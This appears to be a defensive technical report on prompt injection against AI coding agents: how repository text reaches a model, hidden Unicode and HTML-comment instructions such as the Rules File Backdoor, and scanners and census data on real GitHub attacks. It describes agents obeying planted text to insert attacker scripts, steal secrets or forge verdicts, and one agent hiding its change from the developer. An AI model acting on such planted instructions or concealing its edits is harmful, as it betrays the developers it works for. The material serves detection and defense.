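# Detecting and containing malicious instructions to AI coding tools in code repositories

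## How text in a repository comes to steer a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project and acts on it by editing files, running commands or using other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, looks for the source files involved, edits them and runs the tests again. The project is usually stored in a repository, a folder that holds its files and their history. Many repositories are public and hosted on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change (a "pull request").

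An agent may read any text in a repository, and some of that text comes from people the developer has never met. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. A chat model that follows such text may give a bad answer, but a coding agent may run a command on the developer's machine.

### One session, step by step

A coding agent combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that controls what text the model receives and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a Codex session in which the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the page that introduces a project to its readers.

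Before adding the user's request, the harness builds a long prompt from a system message, the list of tools the model may call, OpenAI's general instructions for the model, a description of the agent's permissions, the project's own guidance for agents, and a note of the current folder. The request comes last, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. Each item has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

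In this example, the model first outputs a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file, in the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model may then request another command, and this cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message to the user. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A sentence that the agent read at step 2 is therefore still in the prompt at step 40, alongside the user's request, unless the harness has since condensed the conversation into a summary.

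The model's output becomes a command because the harness runs it. The harness receives only the line the model wrote, with no record of which earlier sentence prompted it.

Claude Code can run anything that the user could run from the same terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a stricter harness, notes that an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. A sandbox, enforced outside the model, limits access to files, processes and the network, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin says Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. An MCP server, a helper program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, has to enforce its own limits.

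Coding agents automatically load guidance from a project's instruction files, which typically contain coding conventions and test commands. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads files named AGENTS.md before it does any work. It goes from the top folder of the project down to the current one and joins the files into a single text, up to 32 KiB by default. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it, and loads those in subfolders once it accesses a file there. Both products pass this guidance to the model under the "user" label, which they also use for the person's own request.

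Anthropic tells users that CLAUDE.md files are "context, not enforced configuration". The model is meant to follow them, but nothing guarantees that it will. A rule in CLAUDE.md that forbids reading password files is therefore an unreliable defense, because other text the agent has read may override it.

The set of files that load automatically also changes with the software. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. By late November, it read AGENTS.md wherever it found no CLAUDE.md. A routine update can therefore cause a file written for one agent to start steering another.

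The agent reads the rest on demand: the README, source code with its comments, an issue, a web page, the output of a test run. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Claude Code loads a skill's short description at the start and its full text only when the skill is used.

### No firm line between instructions and data

A similar problem occurs in SQL injection, where an attacker types database code into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers fixed this by sending the query and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word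 or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from other text.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but in this view they can only lower the odds of an attack on a language model and limit the damage.

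Model makers use role labels to try to separate instructions from other text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models to test whether this separation holds. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels on that activity.

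The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's openly available models, the passages of reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so the result depended on the wording and hardly at all on the labels. The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

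Model makers train against prompt injection, and the training works against familiar attacks. In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. The researchers suspect that the models have memorised known attack patterns, which would help little against new ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) partly supports this with results from later models. Planted text that imitated another role got GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to carry out a task more than 80% as often as a real user's request did, although Opus 5 resisted with one tool-output format. Both models now have successors that may do better, but it would still be risky for a control to assume perfect resistance.

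### Who writes the text, and whose agent reads it

The danger of a piece of text depends a good deal on where it sits. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a census of hidden text on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo (2026) classify locations by who writes there and whose agent reads the text. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, write its README, but the agents that read it mostly belong to visitors, such as a developer who asks an agent to build the project into their own software. An attack in the README therefore harms the visitor, and it requires a maintainer who is willing to attack the project's users or who accepts a stranger's edit without noticing what it contains.

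Issues and pull requests let outsiders target a repository's maintainers. Any account holder can write them, and the maintainers' own agents read them to label reports, review code or fix bugs. Those agents often hold credentials that can change the repository, so an outsider looking for a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority, would naturally start here.

Instruction files should belong with the README, since maintainers control them, but this can fail in automated pipelines. A CI agent runs in a project's automated build and review pipeline, often in response to an issue or a pull request. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran CI agents in live GitHub pipelines and found that an outsider could get the reviewing agent to load an instruction file from a pull request as trusted guidance before any maintainer had accepted the change.

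| Text | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| README | Maintainers, and contributors whose edits they accept | Visitors' agents, on demand |
| Instruction file in the accepted project | Maintainers, and contributors whose edits they accept | The agent of anyone who opens the project, automatically |
| Issue, pull request or comment | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' agents, when an event triggers them or on demand |
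| Instruction file inside an unaccepted pull request | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' CI agents, automatically in some set-ups |

Whether a text counts as an attack also depends on who wrote it and who reads it. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. A project can configure its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check, possibly in nearly the same words, is attacking it. Even a well-built program that checks only the words will struggle to tell the two apart.

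### What a control has to catch, and where it can act

Three sorts of content call for different controls.

Hidden text reaches the agent but is not visible to a person looking at the rendered page. For example, GitHub omits HTML comments when it renders a file, but an agent that receives the raw file gets them in full. Invisible Unicode characters can also hide text within an ordinary line. A program can look for signs of hidden text without understanding the message.

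Plain-language instructions in full view leave no such trace. A README may contain an instruction to run a certain script before anything else, but thousands of legitimate READMEs do too, so a person or a model has to judge what following the instruction would do.

Agent configuration is the set of project or user settings that control which tools, helper programs and commands an agent may start. It can include hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated that once a developer has accepted a folder as trusted, such settings can run code from the repository before the developer has typed anything. The model does not decide whether this code runs, so its resistance to prompt injection cannot prevent it.

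An organisation can step in at four moments:

1. Before a change is accepted. A reviewer or a scanner checks a pull request, an instruction file or a skill before it enters the project or a developer's machine.
2. Before the agent reads. The harness can remove or withhold text. Claude Code, for example, strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md file when it loads the file automatically, though the comments remain if the agent later opens the same file with its reading tool.
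3. When a command is proposed. The harness can pause and ask the user, as Claude Code does in its manual mode. In its auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky.
4. When the command runs. A sandbox or a narrow set of credentials restricts what the command can reach, whatever led the model to write it.

David C would put most of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do, because attackers can endlessly rephrase a message that a filter blocks. The argument is strong for text. For settings that start programs, there is no third moment, because no model proposes a command and nobody gets to approve it. The remaining defenses are review beforehand, the trust prompt (the question a coding tool shows before it accepts a folder's settings) and limits on the machine itself.

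### Reading the numbers

A detector is any program or model that labels text or files as malicious or benign, and a scanner is a detector that someone runs on a repository. Suppose a scanner checks 1,010 files, 10 of which are malicious, and flags 8 of the malicious files and 50 of the 1,000 benign ones. Its recall, the share of malicious items it flags, is 80%, and the two malicious files it didn't flag are its misses. Its false positive rate, the share of benign items it flags, is 5%.

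Somebody has to read all 58 alarms, and 50 of them are false. Real attacks are also far rarer than one file in a hundred. Nakibly and Babo found about one per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At that frequency, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 165,000 false alarms for each attack.

A single accuracy figure can hide a useless detector. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well three simulated benchmarks predicted which of 69 attack routes would work in live pipelines, where 14 did. Two of the benchmarks predicted no successes at all, and so agreed with reality 79.7% of the time. The third, AgentDojo, caught 4 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 55 that failed, for an agreement of 73.9%. The only one that detected anything came out with the lowest score. (With so few successes its recall is uncertain too: 4 in 14 is compatible with anything from about 12% to 55%.)

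Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an agent, with or without a control around it, follows the planted instructions. If an agent is given each of the 10 malicious files ten times and follows the instructions in 15 of the 100 trials, the rate is 15%. Multiplying this by the scanner's 20% miss rate gives the share of attacks that get through, 3%, only if the two failures are unrelated. The agent's model may well fail to recognize the same malicious text that the scanner misses.

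Published attack success rates depend on the test conditions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases for Codex and 16.7% for Claude Code, or seven and five of 30 cases. The Claude Code runs used Sonnet 4.5, by now an old model, and completed the user's real task in only 36.7% of cases, so Claude Code may appear safer partly because it got less done. The setting and the number of attempts can matter even more. VentureBeat reported in 2026, from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

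## Invisible characters in rule files, and scanning for them

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, calls its instruction files rule files. Teams share them between projects, and developers download them from public collections. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed that these files can contain instructions that are invisible to a person who opens them.

### The Rules File Backdoor

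*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a demonstration that Pillar called the "Rules File Backdoor". On screen, the rule file showed ordinary advice on writing good HTML, but it also held a second text in invisible characters. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the agent included an extra script tag that would make a visitor's browser load and run code from a site under the attacker's control. The agent's reply to the developer did not mention the tag.

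The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and instructed the model not to mention the change. Pillar filmed the same attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The videos show that the attack worked in early 2025, but Pillar published no success rate, so they don't establish how often it worked.

A rule file affects every later session for everyone on the project, and when someone copies the project, the file is often copied along with it. Pillar found that the characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests, including those that add rules to the public collections, so human review would not have helped much.

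Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and repeated this two days later after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. That answer is incomplete, because a careful developer could have noticed the script tag in the finished page but could not have reviewed the instruction that produced it, which GitHub's review page did not show.

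GitHub did act on 1 May, when its website began displaying a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) refers readers to Pillar's report for background. The warning advises readers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters, but it does not block anything. Visual Studio Code highlights them by default, though other editors may not. In January 2026, *vim does not display unicode variation selectors* (Iñiguez Goia, 2026) reported that the text editor Vim left one family of these characters invisible.

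The warning is also narrow. Two weeks after it appeared, the lead developer of the download tool curl complained in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that GitHub did not flag proposed changes that swapped a character for a look-alike. GitHub told him the same day that it was working on a fix.

### Four families of characters

Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write it in base 16 after "U+", so a capital L is U+004C. Most code points have a visible shape, but some are invisible because they are meant to adjust the text around them. Attackers use four families of these invisible characters.

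The tag block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F and contains an invisible twin for each character of ASCII, the basic set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode meant these characters for labelling the language of a text and has since deprecated that use, though some flag emoji still need them. The twin's code point is the ordinary one plus E0000. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists the characters of a hidden phrase that ends in the word "Log":

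| Visible letter | Ordinary code point | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| L | U+004C | U+E004C |
| o | U+006F | U+E006F |
| g | U+0067 | U+E0067 |

Subtracting E0000 from each tag character gives the word back. A scanner can therefore print the hidden message as well as detect it.

Zero-width characters take up no space on the line. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that the zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages written without visible spaces, such as Thai and Khmer. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect, which matters in Persian and many Indian scripts. To hide a message, an attacker can use one zero-width character as a 0 and another as a 1, with eight invisible characters for each hidden letter.

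Bidirectional controls tell software where right-to-left text, such as Arabic or Hebrew, starts and stops within left-to-right text. They don't encode any words, but they can make the screen show characters in a different order from the one in the file. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, follows the order in the file. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson published Trojan Source, an attack that used this mismatch to put vulnerabilities into source code that a reviewer could not see. GitHub began warning about such files that October, as announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, more than three years before Pillar's report. With coding agents, hidden text can also contain instructions in ordinary prose, which an agent can follow.

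Variation selectors determine which version of the preceding character is displayed, for example a plain black heart or a red emoji heart. Unicode has 256 of them, enough to represent every possible byte value, so a sequence of them can encode any data. Iñiguez Goia's report links to an account of GlassWorm, malware that used invisible code to spread through a marketplace for editor extensions.

Any list of only four families of invisible characters is incomplete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 of them invisible. The paper also warns that the same character may be visible in one program and not in another. Variation selectors belong to neither category, so they are in addition to the 130.

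### Whether current models still read them

The attack needs a model that can read the characters and is willing to act on them, and 2026 tests give a mixed picture.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to reply with a different answer. Across 8,308 replies, how often the models obeyed depended mostly on whether they could run Python code and whether they were told that hidden characters were present. With neither, they obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. With the code tool alone, they obeyed between 0 and 11% of the time. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those encoded in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters.

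A coding agent always has the code tool, so the 0 to 11% range applies to a planted file that contains only hidden text. To reach the higher rates, an attacker would also have to get an explanation of the encoding into the prompt, which a reviewer might notice.

Tests of chat products came out quite differently. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) used tag characters to hide an instruction in homework assignments, so that a teacher could tell when a student had pasted the assignment into a chatbot. The instruction was to add a reminder about honest work and a fixed code word. By the end of July 2026, Claude models up to version 4, Gemini and Grok had added the code word in all twelve trials, and the latest GPT-5 models had never added it. The researchers infer that OpenAI removes the characters before the model receives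 them.

The two studies appear to contradict each other on Claude 4, though the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Graves's hidden instruction competed with the visible question, and a reply counted only if it gave the hidden answer alone. Aiersilan and colleagues asked the model to add a line to an answer it could otherwise give in full. An attack like Pillar's resembles the second case because the developer gets the page they asked for, plus one line.

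In August, Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden text in all six trials. When the visible text forbade any extra lines, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden text in all six trials, and Grok 4.5 did in five. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions and that it had not followed them. In all these trials, the user had pasted the text into their own message, which normally has more authority than a file in a repository.

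There is less evidence about files that a coding agent loads by itself. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that in early February 2026, Claude Code followed instructions written in tag characters in a skill and ran a command, with automatic approval of shell commands switched on. On 10 February, Claude Code consistently refused in the same test. The post says it is unclear whether Anthropic made this change on purpose, and reports finding no such protection for skills on Anthropic's chat website.

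Hiding an instruction does not seem to make a model more likely to follow it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a public attack competition, attempts that encoded or hid their text succeeded 3.4% of the time over 24,829 tries. This group includes invisible characters, other encodings, and text hidden by page styling. Attempts that presented the task as a game or a simulation succeeded about as often, at 3.7%. Invisible characters help the attacker because human reviewers miss them, and a better model does not fix that.

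### A scanner, step by step

A scanner for these characters needs no AI and can run on every file in a project.

1. Read the file's raw bytes and decode them as UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text. Report any bytes that do not decode.
2. Compare each code point with a list of ranges for the four families.
3. For each match, look at the neighbouring characters to see whether it has a legitimate use there.
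4. Report the file, the line and the code points of whatever remains, with the decoded text where there is any.
5. End with an error, so that the build pipeline rejects the change.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A scanner that flags every invisible character will reject heart emoji and correctly written Persian, so people will soon switch it off.

In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, a March proposal to the Unicode Consortium, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) give usable rules for when an invisible character is "misplaced", meaning that it has no reasonable interpretation where it stands. A variation selector is misplaced unless it directly follows a character that it can modify. A tag character is misplaced outside a valid emoji sequence. Two identical invisible characters in a row are almost always misplaced, except among tag characters,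 since a flag's code may contain a double letter. Freytag, Davis and Scherer give prompt injection as one of the reasons for the rules, and ask that software display misplaced characters as a missing-character symbol. In May the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced that version 18.0 would revise the standard's text on variation sequences.

The table combines these rules with stricter ones that a project can reasonably choose for its instruction files and source code.

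| Family | Main code points | Legitimate use | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Some flag emoji | Any outside a valid emoji sequence |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Persian, Arabic and Indian scripts; line breaks in Thai or Khmer; combined emoji; U+FEFF at the start of a file | Repeats, and any between Latin letters |
| Bidirectional controls | U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right text | Any in a file without right-to-left text |
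| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Emoji style, variants of Chinese characters | Any that does not directly follow a character it can modify |

The rule on repeats also catches messages written in zero-width characters that stand for 0 and 1, because all but the shortest messages will contain the same digit twice in a row. The table has no good automatic test for bidirectional controls in projects that contain Arabic or Hebrew, so a person has to review them.

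Suppose a rule file has three lines. The first asks for two-space indentation and ends with the tag characters for "Log". The second contains a red heart emoji, which is a heart character followed by a variation selector. The third is a Persian sentence with a zero-width non-joiner inside a word. All three look normal on screen. The scanner accepts the second and third lines, and reports three misplaced tag characters on line 1 that decode to "Log".

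Some scanners use thresholds instead. Embrace The Red's scanner gives high priority to runs of more than ten tag characters and to files with more than 100 scattered invisible characters. The first threshold leaves room for flag emoji such as Scotland's, which uses six tag characters. Thresholds are simple and tolerate stray characters in a large collection of files. But an instruction file is short and the agent will follow it, so even one misplaced character is worth checking.

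If step 4 prints the decoded text to the build log, a CI agent that reads the log will also read the prompt injection. The full text therefore belongs in a report for people rather than in the log.

### At commit, at merge or before the agent reads

A check at commit runs on the developer's machine when they save a change to the project's history. It gives the quickest result and suits someone who has just copied a rule file from a public collection. But developers can skip it, and a stranger who sends a pull request may never have installed it.

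A check at merge runs on the project's servers and applies equally to everyone's changes. Curl has one that validates every UTF-8 sequence in all the files in its repository, according to daniel.haxx.se. If a project makes the check mandatory, flagged files cannot be merged. But agents also read text that never goes through a merge, such as issues, web pages and other people's repositories. A CI agent may also load an instruction file from a pull request while the check on it is still running.

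Only a filter in the harness, just before the text reaches the model, can cover those. GitHub has a filter for its hosted Copilot agent that tries to remove invisible or masked text before passing it on, according to Zhade (2025) in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*. GitHub's documentation describes this filter for issues and comments but does not mention rule files, so it might not have stopped Pillar's attack. An organisation that uses another company's agent depends on that company to build the filter and apply it to every source of text.

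If a scan finds invisible characters at merge, blocking the merge is better than removing the characters, because it keeps the evidence and somebody finds out that a contributor or a public collection supplied a file with a hidden message. A false alarm causes a short delay.

When a filter runs just before an agent reads text, removing invisible characters is usually the only practical choice, because an agent that stopped at every stray character in an issue would get little done. But removal has to be selective. Graves warns that stripping every zero-width character damages Indian scripts and combined emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that hidden-text encodings use. An agent that edits a stripped copy of a file may also save it without the joiners, which would misspell Persian words. Silent removal leaves the attack in place for the next agent, so the filter should at least keep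 a record.

### How often the characters turn up

Invisible Unicode appears very rarely in the READMEs of popular GitHub repositories, and almost always for innocent reasons. In their November 2026 census, Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories and found it in 1,777, or 0.09%. They decoded every instance by hand. Nearly all came from emoji and flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, font variants or copying and pasting. A few were demonstrations in security-testing projects, or copies of one well-known jailbreak (a text meant to make a model drop its safety rules) that lists of favourite projects had imported automatically.

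One README used tag characters to ask language models, "especially copilot", to praise every commit by a particular contributor, address the repository's author by an honorific and keep the request confidential. Nakibly and Babo do not count it as an attack. A separate review of 587 hits in the READMEs of newly created repositories found no prompt injection. Embrace The Red's scan of two skill collections found emoji and test cases for security scanners, but nothing malicious.

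Judging by these numbers, a scanner should raise few false alarms. Even with no further filtering, the census's detector flagged about one README in 1,100, and the test for misplaced characters would clear many of those. The numbers are weaker evidence of the danger to rule files, which the census did not cover. In issues, pull requests and comments, it looked only for HTML comments. An attacker targeting a particular team would also have little reason to put invisible characters in a popular README.

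The check takes little effort, so it is worth running anyway. It is almost completely reliable for tag characters because it looks for any that appear outside a flag emoji, however the hidden message is worded. Long runs of variation selectors are almost as clear. But the scanner misses anything written in ordinary characters, including HTML comments, look-alike letters and instructions in full view. If Pillar had typed its request for the extra script into the rule file in plain English, the file would have passed.

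## Hidden comments on GitHub, and removing them before an agent reads

An HTML comment is text between two markers that hide it on the rendered page, but it remains in the raw text that an agent receives. Programmers use these comments to leave notes for whoever edits the file next. Microsoft (2026) reported prompt injection attempts hidden in HTML comments in public repositories whose automated workflows use AI.

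The best evidence on how often this happens is the November 2026 census by Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware.

### How the census worked

The largest part of the census covers every public issue and pull request opened on GitHub from June to September 2026, 95.1 million in all. A public archive of GitHub events added about 47.6 million items, including comments, going back to August 2025. Nakibly and Babo also collected the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories (a star is a user's bookmark and a rough measure of popularity) and of 250,000 repositories created during one week in October.

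The detector checks whether text is hidden, regardless of its wording. It extracts HTML comments from the text of issues, pull requests and comments, skipping any inside code blocks because GitHub displays those as written. It then discards the routine markers left by known bots and apps. The process needs no language model and handles about 4,300 items per second on a laptop-class machine, so the whole collection takes roughly nine hours.

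Most of the text the search finds is harmless, such as notes to editors or commented-out passages. A fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, therefore screened the results, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, re-examined what Luna had flagged.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments in the census | 142,716,078 |
| Detector finds hidden text | 4,902,477 |
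| Fast model flags it | 34,448 |
| Stronger model keeps it | 13,141 |
| Template check leaves it | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm it | 2,281 |

The template check handles hidden instructions that come from the project itself. Many projects supply a template for new issues and pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new item. If that guidance includes an instruction to AI agents, a detector finds it in an outside contributor's pull request even though the contributor didn't write it.

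Nakibly and Babo fetched every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and compared the hidden text with them. Two texts matched if they differed only in case, punctuation and spacing, or if one contained the other and was no more than twice as long. They also matched if they shared at least 85% of the distinct words in the two, such as 17 out of 20. This step removed 7,890 items, or 60% of what the stronger model had kept. An organisation that scans its own repositories needs the same check, or its own templates may set off an alarm with every pull request.

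Reviewers then examined each of the remaining 5,251 items in full, along with its repository and sometimes the repository's code. They discarded 1,901 as false alarms or as owners testing their own agents. Another 1,028 were markers that only ordinary programs read, or for which the reviewers could find no reader. A second reviewer labelled a sample of 243 items without seeing the first labels. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

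### Why keywords and labels failed

A simpler method is to search for typical phrases. Nakibly and Babo tried this on one month of issues, pull requests and comments, using 3,721 phrases used to tell a model to drop its instructions or take on a new role. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of programs that detect or clean up injections. The rest were mostly notices against AI, checklists and games.

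Attackers can also avoid the phrases that the keyword search looks for. In one case, a player of a small Discord game asked for a new command and hid in the request a line asking that the command quietly award the player a million points. The bot files such requests as issues, and a coding agent implements them. The text reads like any other feature request. Nakibly and Babo do not report how many attacks the keyword search missed.

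The language models did better at finding candidates, but their verdicts were poor. Of the items left after the template check, they labeled 1,019 as attacks, and reviewers upheld 32 of them. Reviewers rejected 830 altogether and found that 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, often written in the commanding tone of an attack. The remaining 56 were other harmless uses. The stronger model was given the title, the hidden text and the repository name, but not the visible body, the author's history or the code that reads a marker. Without those, it is hard to tell whose agent a text addresses. The models gave another 11 real attacks a milder label, and only the human review caught them.

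The 987 wrong labels amount to about one in 145,000 of the 142.7 million items. Few detectors in this field are likely to achieve a lower false positive rate, but 97% of the alarms were still false because real attacks are so rare. The labels can be used to rank items for human review, but using them to block items automatically would mostly affect innocent contributors.

### Four uses of hidden text

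The 2,281 confirmed findings, in 435 repositories, fall into four groups.

| Use | Findings | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Content override, which steers what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Defensive text, which restricts or exposes agents | 345 | 15% | A form forbids agents to fill in the part reserved for a person |
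| Attacks | 43 | 2% | A false note to an agent that sorts new issues |

Coordination is also growing fastest, from 1.9 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. This accounts for nearly all of the rise in the rate of all findings, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15, 5, 8 and 4 in the four months.

Maintainers seldom use hidden text in READMEs to attack the people who use their work. Of the two million READMEs from popular repositories, 107 held hidden text aimed at agents, and four of those were attacks. The four contained only two different texts, because each text also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One, added by the project's own lead developer, told language models to buy tokens. The other told coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user for confirmation. The READMEs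 in the 250,000 new repositories contained no attacks.

### Whom the attacks targeted

Of the 43 attacks outside READMEs, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. More than half were aimed at a particular agent that the project runs: 17 at triage agents (which sort and label new issues), five at CI agents and two at code review agents. Nineteen were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named tools or output fields of the target agent that appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files.

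In 19 cases the attacker aimed to steal secrets such as access tokens. In eight, the attacker tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by having a triage agent pass an issue as already reviewed. In the other 16, the attacker wanted the agent to do a side task. That last count is inflated because one account posted the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories, instructing any agent that took up the work to star all of the account's repositories first. Counting those eleven as one raises the share of attacks on the six big vendors from 44% to 58%.

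Some of the people behind these attacks may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and the accounts had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because a successful probe can deliver real secrets to whoever set it up.

On 10 November, 34 of the 43 items were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue, so maintainers have to delete the issue or edit out the hidden text.

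### What the census could not see

The count of attacks is a lower bound. The census excluded instructions in visible titles and visible issue bodies, and it did not search code, commit messages (the notes saved with each change) or instruction files. Coverage of comments is thin. By August 2026 the archive held about 2% of the issue volume that the full collection recorded. The archive also lacks pull request descriptions from 9 October 2025 onwards, which leaves a gap until June. Human review corrected the two models' false alarms but could not recover attacks the models had missed.

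Nakibly and Babo also left out 30 hidden commands aimed at ordinary build scripts with no AI in them. Owen (2026) reports in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that Radware found at least 83 posts with such commands in 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. Cleaning the text that goes to an agent does not protect a script that pastes the original text into a command.

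The gap between the rendered page and the raw text also exists outside issues and on platforms other than GitHub. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes it in skill files. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden instructions on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and building software, can steer a coding agent that works with a developer's permissions.

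### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by giving them to five models. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack addressed, with a short system prompt and four tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mocks that recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. Every model received every item twice, once as written and once without its HTML comments, for 430 runs.

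| Model | Followed the attack, of 43 | No answer, comments present | No answer, comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight attacks, one only partly. Four of the eight forged a verdict, and four were aimed at secrets or details of the machine. Seven targeted triage agents, which matters because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

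No model followed an attack once the comments were removed. This was to be expected, because the malicious instruction was gone and Nakibly and Babo counted an action as compliance only if the same model did not also take it on the cleaned item. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments because the detector looked for nothing else in issues and pull requests. The result confirms that the visible parts of these items held no working attack, but it doesn't show what would happen if attackers responded to the filter by putting their instructions in visible text.

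The columns on missing answers are more informative. Opus returned nothing for 22 of the 43 raw items, but for only six after cleaning. An agent that returns nothing has resisted the attack, but it hasn't sorted the issue, and any stranger could cause that with a hidden comment. So removing hidden comments has some value even for a model that never obeys them.

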